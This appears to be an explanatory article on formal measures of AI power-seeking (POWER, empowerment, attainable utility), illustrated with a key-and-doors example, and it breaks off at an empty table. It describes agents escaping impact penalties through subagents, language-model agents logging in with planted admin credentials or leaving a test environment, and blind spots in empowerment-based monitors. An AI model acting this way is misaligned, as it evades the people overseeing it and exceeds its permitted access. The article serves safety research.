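# Indexical and world-centric definitions of power in formal accounts of power-seeking

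## An agent's power and the world's possibilities

In AI safety research, power-seeking is the tendency of an agent to gain control over its surroundings because control helps with almost any goal. People with very different plans all want money, for example, while someone tied to a chair can carry out hardly any plan. Researchers call such widely useful means convergent instrumental goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that highly intelligent machines would pursue them too, perhaps in ways that harm people. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, among others, thought this worry came from wrongly attributing human drives to software. Formal work on the question needs a way to measure power numerically, or at least to rank situations by how much power an agent has in them.

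One use of such a number is to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined POWER as roughly an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought the claim might predict rather little because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

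Others use the measure of power to restrain agents. Designers often specify the wrong goal, and an agent that pursues it hard can do large and irreversible damage. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore proposes an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward when its actions change how well it could pursue various other goals. Finally, the measure can itself be the objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes human power an AI system's goal. The system steers towards states in which people can attain many different things, without estimating which of them they want.

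The value of an indexical measure of power depends on whose power is being measured, so an AI and its owner can have different amounts of power in the same situation. A world-centric measure names no particular agent and depends only on what happens, or could happen, in the world, regardless of who brings it about.

Philosophers of language call words such as "I" and "here" indexical, because what they refer to shifts with the speaker. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, brought the term into this debate in February 2020, in a series of short posts about impact penalties. The series, listed under his summary post *Subagents and impact measures*, includes *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* and an appendix on the mathematics of "indexical" measures. His example of a non-indexical penalty was twenty billion questions, which penalizes an agent for changes in the expected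 values of very many variables that describe the world. The distinction mattered to him because an agent can sometimes escape an indexical penalty by building a second machine to act in its place.

The idea predates Armstrong's term for it. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence in bits, and used the word "agent-centric" in their title. Heitzig and Potham draw much the same distinction without using Armstrong's term. They object that earlier impact penalties take the agent's perspective and do not measure what humans can do.

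### States, actions and optimal value

Most of the measures in this field assume the same simple model of decision-making, the Markov decision process (MDP). In the textbook version, given in Ding (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, an MDP has a set of states, each of which describes how things stand at a moment, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to any other. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a discount factor, γ, determines how much later rewards count. At each step, the agent sees the state, acts, receives a reward and finds itself in the next state. The process is called Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there.

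A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. The choice may involve chance, and in general it can depend on the whole history. In an MDP, at least one of the best policies depends only on the current state, so the agent can ignore the history without doing worse.

Discounting works like compound interest in reverse. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 at every step from now on adds up to 10. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. The optimal value of a state is then the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

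$$V^*_R(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots\right],\qquad s_0=s$$

Here R is the reward function, π is a policy, and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through. The 𝔼 averages over randomness in the transitions, and the maximum selects the best policy.

A reward function can represent a goal, so optimal value measures how well placed the agent is to achieve that goal. Turner and colleagues remove the reward function from the model, leaving only the environment. One can then try different goals in that environment and see in which states an agent would do well on many of them.

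An MDP models only one agent and includes everyone else's behavior in the transition probabilities. To describe the power of an AI and of a person in the same world, a model can give each of them a set of actions and let the next state depend on what both do. Heitzig and Potham use such a model, with one robot, any number of humans and no built-in rewards for any of them. With several agents, the maximum in the formula is ambiguous, because it could be taken over the policies of any one agent or of all of them together.

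### One key and four doors

A small example shows the ambiguity. A person and an AI stand in a hall with four locked doors and one key. Each door leads to a different permanent outcome for the world, so opening one rules out the other three. At the next step, whoever holds the key opens a door of their choice, while the other can only wait. The setup is deterministic.

The six states so far are "the person has the key", "the AI has the key" and the four outcomes. A seventh state comes before them, in which the key lies on a table within the AI's reach. The AI can take the key or leave it, and if the AI leaves it, the person picks it up. With this state added, the example covers all three purposes: predicting whether an AI with an unknown goal takes the key, penalizing the AI for taking it, and giving the AI a reason to leave it.

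Whichever party has the key, the AI or the person, decides which of the four outcomes comes about, and the other has no say. As a pair, they can bring about any of the four if they both want it, no matter who has the key. The example is artificial in this respect, because a shift of control usually also creates or destroys possibilities, as when the new holder knows how to use a tool that the old one did not. Here only control changes hands, so if a measure differs between the two states, the difference must come from whose power it is.

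Heitzig and Potham (2025) built a similar but more complex scene for an experiment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In their gridworld, a small map of squares, a locked door blocks a person's way, and only the robot can fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside.

### Three questions to put to any formula

Most formulas for power take a maximum or an average over policies, and the result can depend on whose policies they are. If the person has the key, changing the AI's policy makes no difference, so a maximum over the AI's policies has no effect, while a maximum over the person's policies, or over pairs of policies, ranges over all four outcomes.

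Game theorists describe power by listing, for every group of players, the sets of outcomes to which that group can confine the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates the method with the Council of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could pass or block a proposal alone, but the three largest could together pass any proposal the Commission made. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other five countries each had an even number of votes and so could never total exactly 11. Under the same voting rule, power therefore ranges from none to complete control, depending on the group.

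A formula can also be written without singling out any agent. Twenty billion questions compares the world as it is with the world as it would otherwise have been, without varying anyone's choices. Joint power is what several agents could achieve if they all chose their policies for the same goal. It avoids singling anyone out only if it varies the choices of everyone who can act. The joint power of two agents picked from a crowd is an indexical measure of that pair.

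An agent's power also depends on how the other agents are assumed to behave. Suppose the AI holds the key again, but the person now calls out a door number before the AI chooses. If the AI complies, the person can get any of the four outcomes. If the AI ignores the person, or is assumed, as the worst case, to always open a different door, the person cannot choose the outcome. The person's power thus falls from full to zero, although the AI still holds the key and the formula still varies the same agent's choices.

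Authors answer this question in quite different ways, sometimes within one calculation. Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the person plan for the worst action that the robot has not publicly ruled out, but they compute the person's actual chances from what the robot will really do. They say they assume the worst case in planning to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Some world-centric measures raise the same question. Joint power does not, because it covers all the agents together and leaves no others whose behaviour must be assumed. But the expected value of a variable depends on what everyone is likely to do, so calculating it requires a forecast of their behaviour.

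Outcomes can be defined as facts about the world or as descriptions from one agent's point of view. "Someone presses the button" is a fact about the world. "I press the button" and "my camera shows a red light" are descriptions from an agent's point of view, and an agent could bring about the second with a piece of coloured film. In a discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one commenter pointed out that this distinction matters a lot. A reward for "the agent itself pressing the red button" stays at zero when another machine presses it. Similarly, outcomes in the Council example can include only whether a proposal passed, or also who voted for it. According to the encyclopedia, neither level of description is right in itself, and the choice depends on what one wants to study.

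In the door example, the way an outcome is described can undo a world-centric design. If the outcome is "the AI has opened door two" instead of "door two is open", no combination of policies can produce it while the person has the key. Even joint power then changes when the key moves, although the formula varies everyone's choices.

The reverse combination is more common and harder to spot. Later in February 2020, Armstrong rewrote his series of posts as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In it, a robot, A, moves around a gridworld with a red button. There is a reward of 1 the first time any robot moves onto the button. This reward is about the world, since it doesn't depend on which robot gets there. But the penalty uses the optimal value of that reward for A, so the maximum runs over A's policies alone. Suppose A is eight moves from the button and a second robot,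 whose fixed programme leads elsewhere, is right next to the button. With γ at 0.9, the value is 0.9 to the eighth power, about 0.43, the same as if the second robot did not exist. The value would be 0.9 if the maximum ran over both robots' policies.

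## Measuring influence in bits with empowerment

Empowerment involves no reward function. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated an agent's actions as messages that travel through the world to the agent's own sensors. The agent's empowerment is the most information it could send itself this way. In their words, it measures the control or influence an agent "has and perceives", so influence the agent cannot perceive does not count.

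In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared their lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues think people value being prepared, and use empowerment to measure preparedness. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

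### From actions to bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information between an action and a sensor reading is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. Empowerment is the largest value that this can take, over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions:

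$$\mathfrak{E}(r)=\max_{p(a)}\ I(A;S\mid r)=\max_{p(a)}\ \big[H(S\mid r)-H(S\mid A,r)\big]$$

Here r is the current state of the world, A is an action or a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and H is entropy. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to calculate how much data a noisy telephone line can carry reliably.

The empowerment formula must use the effects of actions, because an action can correlate with an outcome without causing it. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever clouds gather is more likely to be carrying one when it rains. If they took it on random days instead, this correlation would vanish, so taking the umbrella gives them no empowerment over the rain.

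In the hall with four doors and one key, suppose the person has the key and so has four actions, one for each door. If they choose each with probability one quarter, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which door will open, and knowing the action removes all of it. No other distribution over the actions gives a higher value, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. The AI can only wait, so its empowerment is 0. If the AI has the key instead, its empowerment is 2 bits and the person's is 0.

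In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Salge and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10 maze in which the agent senses its own position. With five moves, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares), depending on where it starts.

Noise reduces empowerment quickly. Suppose the key opens the chosen door with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. Knowing the person's choice then leaves 1.36 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about which door opens. Their empowerment is therefore only 0.64 bits, even though they get the door they want 70% of the time.

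The choice of probabilities matters when some actions are less reliable than others. Suppose doors one to three work perfectly, but trying door four opens one of the four doors at random. Choosing evenly among the four actions conveys 1.32 bits. Under the best distribution, the agent tries door four only about once in 190 times and conveys 1.59 bits. Researchers usually solve problems like this with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which typically starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

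That distribution serves only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. A person who badly wants what is behind door four, for example, will try that door every time. Salge and colleagues stress that even an agent designed to seek empowerment does not choose its actions from the distribution. Such an agent moves to a state where it could do many things, whether or not it then does any of them.

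### Whose actions and whose sensors

Suppose the person has a working key but can't tell which door opens. They still decide which one opens, but all four actions lead to the same sensor reading, so their empowerment is 0 bits, the same as without a key. If there are two doors on each side and they can hear only whether the door was on the left or the right, their empowerment is 1 bit.

Klyubin and colleagues found the same effect in a gridworld with a box in the middle. An agent that could push the box but not sense it had the same empowerment everywhere. When the agent could also sense the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, although its actions had the same effects as before. A box too heavy to push blocked the agent and lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could sense it.

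The original measure is therefore indexical in two ways, through the agent's actions and through its sensors. Some later versions replace the sensor readings with states of the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does this for a person assisted by a robot. The key-holder who can't see the doors then has 2 bits again. But the measure is still indexical because it varies only one agent's actions, and the person still has 2 bits while the AI has 0. Removing this dependence too would require treating both agents' actions as a single joint action, which gives 2 bits no matter who has the key.

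Whoever computes empowerment must also choose how many steps ahead to look. When the key is on the table, the AI can take it or leave it, so its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. With the key in hand, its empowerment is 2 bits, so taking the key looks like a gain. But over two steps, the AI can already reach all four outcomes before it takes the key, so taking it only preserves the 2 bits it had. Over very long horizons, the measure can stop distinguishing between states. An agent with enough moves can reach every square of a maze from every other square, so its empowerment is the same everywhere.

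Too much detail in the sensor readings causes the same problem. If the readings include a record of every past action, each sequence of actions leads to a different reading, and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring empowerment per joule, and warn that such figures are comparable only if they use the same horizon, level of detail and energy accounting. Comparing an AI's empowerment with a person's requires the same caution.

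### Other agents as part of the channel

When several agents act, the usual method is to assume a policy for each of the others and average over what they do. For a human h and a robot r, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write

$$p(s'\mid s,a_h)=\sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r)$$

where P gives the probability of the next state s′ when both have acted, and π_r is the robot's policy. The robot thus becomes part of the human's environment, like a sticky lock.

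While the key is still on the table, the person's empowerment over the doors is 2 bits if the AI is certain to leave the key and 0 if it is certain to take it. If the AI instead takes the key half of the time and then opens a door at random, the door that the person has in mind opens with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8, which gives 0.45 bits. If the outcome also records who opened the door, empowerment rises to 1 bit, because the AI's random choices can then be distinguished from the person's.

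Averaging gives different results from assuming the worst. In the earlier case, the person calls out a number and the AI, which has the key, always opens a different door, so the person can still rule out one door. If the AI picks among the other three at random, the person has 0.42 bits of empowerment. If the AI always opens the next door, returning to door one after door four, the person has the full 2 bits. That figure makes sense if the person knows the rule, since they can name the door before the one they want, but it is very misleading if they don't.

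### Feedback and beliefs

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for open-loop plans, in which the agent fixes all its actions in advance. But people usually look at what has happened before they act again. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, and someone else has just chosen at random whether to flip one of them. Whether or not a plan made beforehand includes flipping the other switch, the light is equally likely to end up on or off, so open-loop empowerment over its final state is 0 bits. A person who looks at the light before acting can set it as they please.

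Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to such closed-loop behavior with a quantity called directed information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out both versions. For actions A and observations O over n steps, directed information is

$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already gave. Ordinary mutual information would be too large because it also includes the influence of observations on the agent's later actions. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over all policies that can react to the agent's past observations. It is 1 bit for the person who looks at the light first.

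In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to make the calculations much harder. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop version, which includes feedback, because the human in their model watches the world while acting. They also count the whole sequence of states, not only the last one. The result is never smaller than the open-loop figure for the final state.

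Another choice is whether to calculate empowerment from the true effects of actions or from the effects the agent believes they have. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the results objective and subjective empowerment. Their example comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act to obtain the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. A T-shaped maze has cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue at the bottom that shows which is which. An agent that enters either arm is stuck there.

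At the start, the agent has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment. Going left and going right each give an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent cannot tell their results apart in advance. If it enters an arm, its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue, each of the three actions has a different, predictable result, and its empowerment rises to log₂3, or about 1.585 bits. Anyone who knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the start, so the cue changes only what the agent knows. An AI could likewise increase its subjective empowerment by reading a manual, without acquiring any new resource.

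The result also depends on what counts as an observation. A standard software version of the maze distinguishes 24 observations, including the agent's position. In that version, empowerment is at its maximum from the first step, and the cue makes no difference. Wilson and colleagues had to simplify the maze to get the figures above.

### Measurements on simulated agents and language models

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated agents that each try to increase their own empowerment. Each agent's channel runs from its own actions to its own later state, with the other agents' actions as noise. The amount of noise depends on the others' action distributions, which depend on the noise those agents face. The program therefore adjusts each agent's distribution in turn until no agent can gain by changing its own.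 To make this feasible, Shah and colleagues approximated the dynamics as linear and the action distributions as Gaussian.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the torque at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, restraining the other through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the researchers made the right-hand agent maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent could get upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

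The other experiment used a flock of 125 agents that tend to copy their neighbors' direction. With copying alone, they came to fly in almost the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximized its control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 with one leader, all the other agents maximized the leader's empowerment. They lined up with each other, and the leader flew in the opposite direction.

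These agents were designed to seek empowerment, so the experiments can't show that agents with other goals would seek it. The pendulum experiments do show that an agent maximizing an indexical measure can come to dominate another agent without having a goal about it. The choice of sensors probably also matters a lot. In an earlier simulation by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that tried to keep as many different views as possible within reach formed a single aligned flock.

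Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied empowerment to AI systems that browse websites and use tools. They measured effective empowerment, the mutual information between an action and a later state under the agent's actual policy rather than the policy that maximizes it. They estimated it from records of the agents' text, using a neural network that learns to treat different descriptions of the same situation as similar. In two simple games where they could calculate the true values, the estimates followed them closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

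Effective empowerment often correlated with success. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, which are now far from the frontier, on the web-browsing tasks in WebArena. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains, but there was no clear relationship in the fourth, online shopping. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, though none of five simpler measures exceeded 0.16.

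Some high scores had little to do with competence. In 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, one model left the test environment for real websites, which inflated its score. On retail customer-service tasks, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many invalid commands and got many different error messages.

In the test most relevant to power-seeking, Song and colleagues hid an administrator's username and password on a page of a shopping site. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative on average, so the negative score is an approximation error. The gap was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to spot agents gaining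 access to restricted systems, without listing the dangerous actions in advance.

This could work for an agent that uses its new access in varied ways. An AI that has the key and always opens door two has 2 bits of empowerment in the original sense, but its effective empowerment is 0 because its action is completely predictable. A monitor based on effective empowerment could therefore miss an agent that has gained much power but is not yet using it.

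### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment. POWER averages how well an agent could do across many goals. In an appendix, they object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and doesn't account for the agent's discount factor. They also give examples in which its results seem wrong.

In some environments, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. One example is a hall with four side rooms, each leading only back to the hall. An agent that starts in the hall can be in any of the four rooms after an odd number of steps, which gives 2 bits, but must be back in the hall after an even number, which gives 0. Empowerment therefore does not converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges as the discount factor approaches 1.

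Another example compares two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one allows more control along the way. In one building, two corridors each lead to a separate room. In a second building, each corridor leads to both rooms. In either building, the agent can choose between two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But only in the second building can it choose the corridor and the room independently. If one corridor and one room are valuable, an agent in the first building may have to give up one of them. POWER is higher in the second building for most distributions of goals.

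These objections to empowerment have good answers. Song and colleagues choose the time of the later state at random, with probabilities set by the discount factor, which addresses the objection about discounting. Counting whole sequences of states breaks the tie between the buildings, because the first allows two routes (1 bit) and the second allows four (2 bits).

However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' closed-loop version counts whole sequences, which gives odd results over long periods. A prisoner who can stay put or step across a cell of two squares can produce 1,024 different sequences in ten steps, which is 10 bits. The key-holder in the hall of doors makes one permanent choice among four outcomes, which is 2 bits. Yet the key-holder has more POWER than the prisoner if the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, because the best of four outcomes is better on average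 than the best of two.

Turner and colleagues themselves suggest a better repair: count only the sequences produced by stationary policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. The hall with side rooms then has 2 bits at every horizon, and the second building still scores higher than the first. The prisoner has three sequences left: staying put, crossing once and pacing back and forth. That is 1.58 bits, less than the key-holder's 2. A small disagreement remains because pacing counts as much as the other two sequences, even though no reward function makes it the only best policy.

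## Measuring the ability to achieve goals with POWER and attainable utility

Empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable results an agent can bring about, whereas POWER takes into account how much better one result might be than another. POWER follows what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP (2021), Alex Turner pointed out that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

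### From visits to optimal value

The calculation starts by describing what a policy does, without mentioning rewards. Suppose the AI in the hall has the key and opens door three, with γ at 0.9. It spends the present step in the state "the AI has the key", which counts as 1. It spends every later step in the state "door three is open", which counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The other five states count as 0. Turner and colleagues call this list of numbers a visit distribution. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is

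$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\mathbf e_{s_t}\right]$$

where **e** is a list with a 1 for the state at time t and a 0 for every other state. The entries always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

The set F(s) contains the visit distributions of all the policies the agent could follow from s. If the AI has the key, F(s) contains four distributions, one for each door. If the person has the key and always opens door two, it contains only one, because nothing the AI does changes which states are visited.

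To find the value of a policy for some goal, one multiplies each state's visits by its reward and adds up the results. If a goal gives 0.3 to the AI's having the key and 0.8 to door three being open, opening door three is worth 1 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. The optimal value is the largest total that any policy achieves:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\mathbf f\in\mathcal F(s)}\ \mathbf f(\gamma)\cdot\mathbf r$$

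Here **r** lists the rewards of all the states. The next step is to average the optimal value over reward functions drawn from some distribution D. The maximum must come before the average because the agent knows its goal when it acts, even if the person measuring its power does not. If one averaged the rewards first, the agent's choices between states with the same average reward would make no difference.

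### Two corrections

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. One is that it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The AI with the key then has an average optimal value of 7.7 at γ = 0.9 and 79.7 at γ = 0.99, although it can choose from the same four doors in both cases.

The other fault is that the average includes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. For example, an agent might be in a comfortable waiting room or a bare one, and in either case a guard moves it to the same cell at the next step. If most goals give comfort a higher reward, the average optimal value is higher in the comfortable room, although the agent has no control in either.

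POWER corrects both faults:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state. The remaining discounted visits add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. For the AI with the key, this average is 0.8 both at γ = 0.9, where it is (7.7 − 0.5)/9, and at γ = 0.99, where it is (79.7 − 0.5)/99.

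### Worked values

With independent uniform rewards, POWER often equals the average maximum of n random numbers between 0 and 1. This is n/(n+1), because n random points divide the interval into n+1 parts of equal average length. In a terminal state, such as permanent shutdown, the agent has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3.

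Turner and colleagues also give a case in between. Suppose the agent can stay in a room or step onto a balcony, but must come back in at the next step. If it prefers the balcony, the best it can do is alternate. The balcony then has a weight of 1/(1+γ) in the average reward per step, and the room has a weight of γ/(1+γ). If the agent prefers the room, it stays there and the room has all the weight. In both cases, the room's reward has a weight of at least γ/(1+γ), and the better of the two rewards gets the rest:

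$$\text{POWER}=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}}{1+\gamma}$$

This is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent, which counts only the next step's reward. It falls to 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 7/12 (about 0.583) as the agent becomes more patient.

In the hall with four doors, the AI's POWER is 4/5 if it has the key. If the person has the key, the AI's POWER is 1/2, whether the person's choice of door is fixed or random. Under this distribution, a value of 1/2 therefore means the AI has no control, rather than half of full control.

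When the key is on the table, taking it leads to a POWER of 4/5 and leaving it leads to 1/2. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average, so taking the key seeks more POWER than leaving it. But taking it hardly increases the POWER of a patient AI, which is already close to 4/5 while the key is within reach. A very impatient AI has a POWER of about 2/3 at that point, because it cares only about whether the next state is "the AI has the key" or "the person has the key", and these two states have separate rewards.

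An unreliable key reduces POWER less than it reduces empowerment. With the unreliable key described earlier, POWER is 0.68, which is 0.18 higher than with no key. A reliable key raises POWER by 0.30, so the unreliable key retains 60% of the advantage, whereas empowerment falls to 32% of its value with a reliable key. An agent that gets the door it wants 70% of the time does well on most goals, even though its choice is hard to infer from the door that opens.

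POWER cannot exceed the average reward of the best state in the world. It reaches this limit if the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. With seven states and independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit is 7/8.

A patient agent's POWER also changes little after a move it can easily reverse. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, its POWER at the two states differs by at most 1−γ. If the AI could hand over the key and take it back at will before anyone opened a door, its POWER with and without the key would differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The difference is 0.3 in the original example because the person uses the key at once and the result is permanent.

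### Attainable utility for a single goal

Attainable utility is the optimal value for one goal, which need not be the agent's own. It measures how well the agent could do if it switched to that goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the attainable utilities for a set of goals as coordinates that describe a state.

The goal "door three is open" gives a reward of 1 for every step at which door three is open. At γ = 0.9, the AI's attainable utility for this goal is 9 if it has the key and 0 if the person has the key and always opens door two. For the goal "door two is open", the AI's attainable utility is 9 in both cases, so measuring it for this goal alone would not show that the AI had lost the key.

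If the AI is equally likely to have any of four goals, each to open a different door, its average attainable utility is 9 with the key and 2.25 without it. Multiplying these averages by (1−γ)/γ, which is 1/9, gives a POWER of 1 with the key and 1/4 without it.

Designers can't average over every possible goal, so they use a small set of auxiliary goals to sample the agent's abilities. In the hall, a randomly chosen door goal has a 3 in 4 chance of revealing the loss of the key, and three independently chosen goals have only a 1 in 64 chance of all missing it. In gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues found that agents that preserved their attainable utility for the auxiliary goals tended to remain able to pursue the correct goal, even if it was not in the set. In the AXRP interview, Turner said that a follow-up study in larger environments needed only one auxiliary goal. Turner explained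 informally that unrelated goals are useful because abilities tend to rise and fall together. For instance, an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, while a faster agent can probably pursue most goals better.

The sample can still mislead if the goals describe the world at the wrong level. Filan gave the example of a gas, where goals about the exact position of every molecule would have little to do with what people care about. Turner thought goals about temperature and pressure would not be right either, and suggested giving the goals the same format as the agent's main reward, which might refer to objects. The follow-up study used a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the reward for the auxiliary goal.

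### Other agents and imperfect agents

POWER and attainable utility are both indexical because the maximum is taken over one agent's policies, with everyone else's behavior included in the transition probabilities. Calculating the person's POWER requires a second model in which the person acts and the AI is part of the environment. In that model, the person's POWER is 4/5 with the key and, if the AI's choice is fixed, 1/2 without it. If the maximum were taken over both parties' policies, the result would be 4/5 no matter who had the key.

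The transition probabilities stay the same while the agent's goal varies. The model can therefore include a person who reacts to the AI's actions, but not one who reacts to its hidden goal. The calculation also assumes that the AI exploits these reactions perfectly. For example, if the person has the key but always opens the next door after the one the AI names, the AI's POWER is 4/5.

Real agents often don't know the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER for imperfect agents, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal.

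Standard POWER and the version for imperfect agents can rank the same two positions in opposite orders. Suppose one corridor leads to two rooms and another leads to three, but two of those three rooms have locks with extremely long codes. With independent uniform rewards, standard POWER is 2/3 in the corridor with two rooms and 3/4 in the one with three. An agent that doesn't know the codes can enter only one of the three rooms, so its POWER under the version for imperfect agents is 1/2 there and still 2/3 in the other corridor. Learning the codes would increase the agent's POWER under this version without changing the building. However, to use this version, evaluators need to know how competent the agent is at pursuing every goal in the distribution.

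Filan asked Turner why attainable utility preservation measured the robot's abilities and not the human's. Breaking a vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it, not because the robot can't. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. If people can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want, its abilities set a lower limit on how well they can do. But Turner acknowledged that the robot's attainable utility need not match people's, since it might, for example, be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

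This argument depends heavily on people being able to correct the robot. If the AI has the key and ignores the person, its attainable utility is maximal for every door goal, but the person has no influence over the outcome. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent seeking POWER is only trying to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might include benefiting humanity or saving the whales.

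### The choice of goals and states

POWER depends on which goals one averages over. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, for example, the shutdown state has the maximum POWER.

Tarsney considers a way to compare power without choosing a distribution of goals. An agent has at least as much power in one situation as in another if, in the first, it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it can bring about in the second. By this standard, the AI has more power with the key than without it. But this standard doesn't rank a key that opens doors one to three against a key that opens doors four and five. With independent uniform rewards, the first key gives a POWER of 3/4 and the second gives 2/3. If the only goal is to open door four, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

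It is also unclear how well a distribution of reward functions represents the goals of trained AI systems. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner now thought the post gave a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in training. An AI system trained with a reward function doesn't necessarily adopt the goal of maximizing it. This seems a bigger problem for predicting what AI systems will do than for measuring their abilities, since one can calculate how well a system could pursue a goal even if training would never produce that goal.

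The result also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Suppose there are nine squares behind each door, and the AI chooses one to stand on permanently as the door opens. A model that includes the AI's position has 36 final states instead of four. If the person has the key, they always open door two, but the AI can still choose among the nine squares there.

| Distribution of goals | POWER if the AI has the key | POWER if the person has the key |
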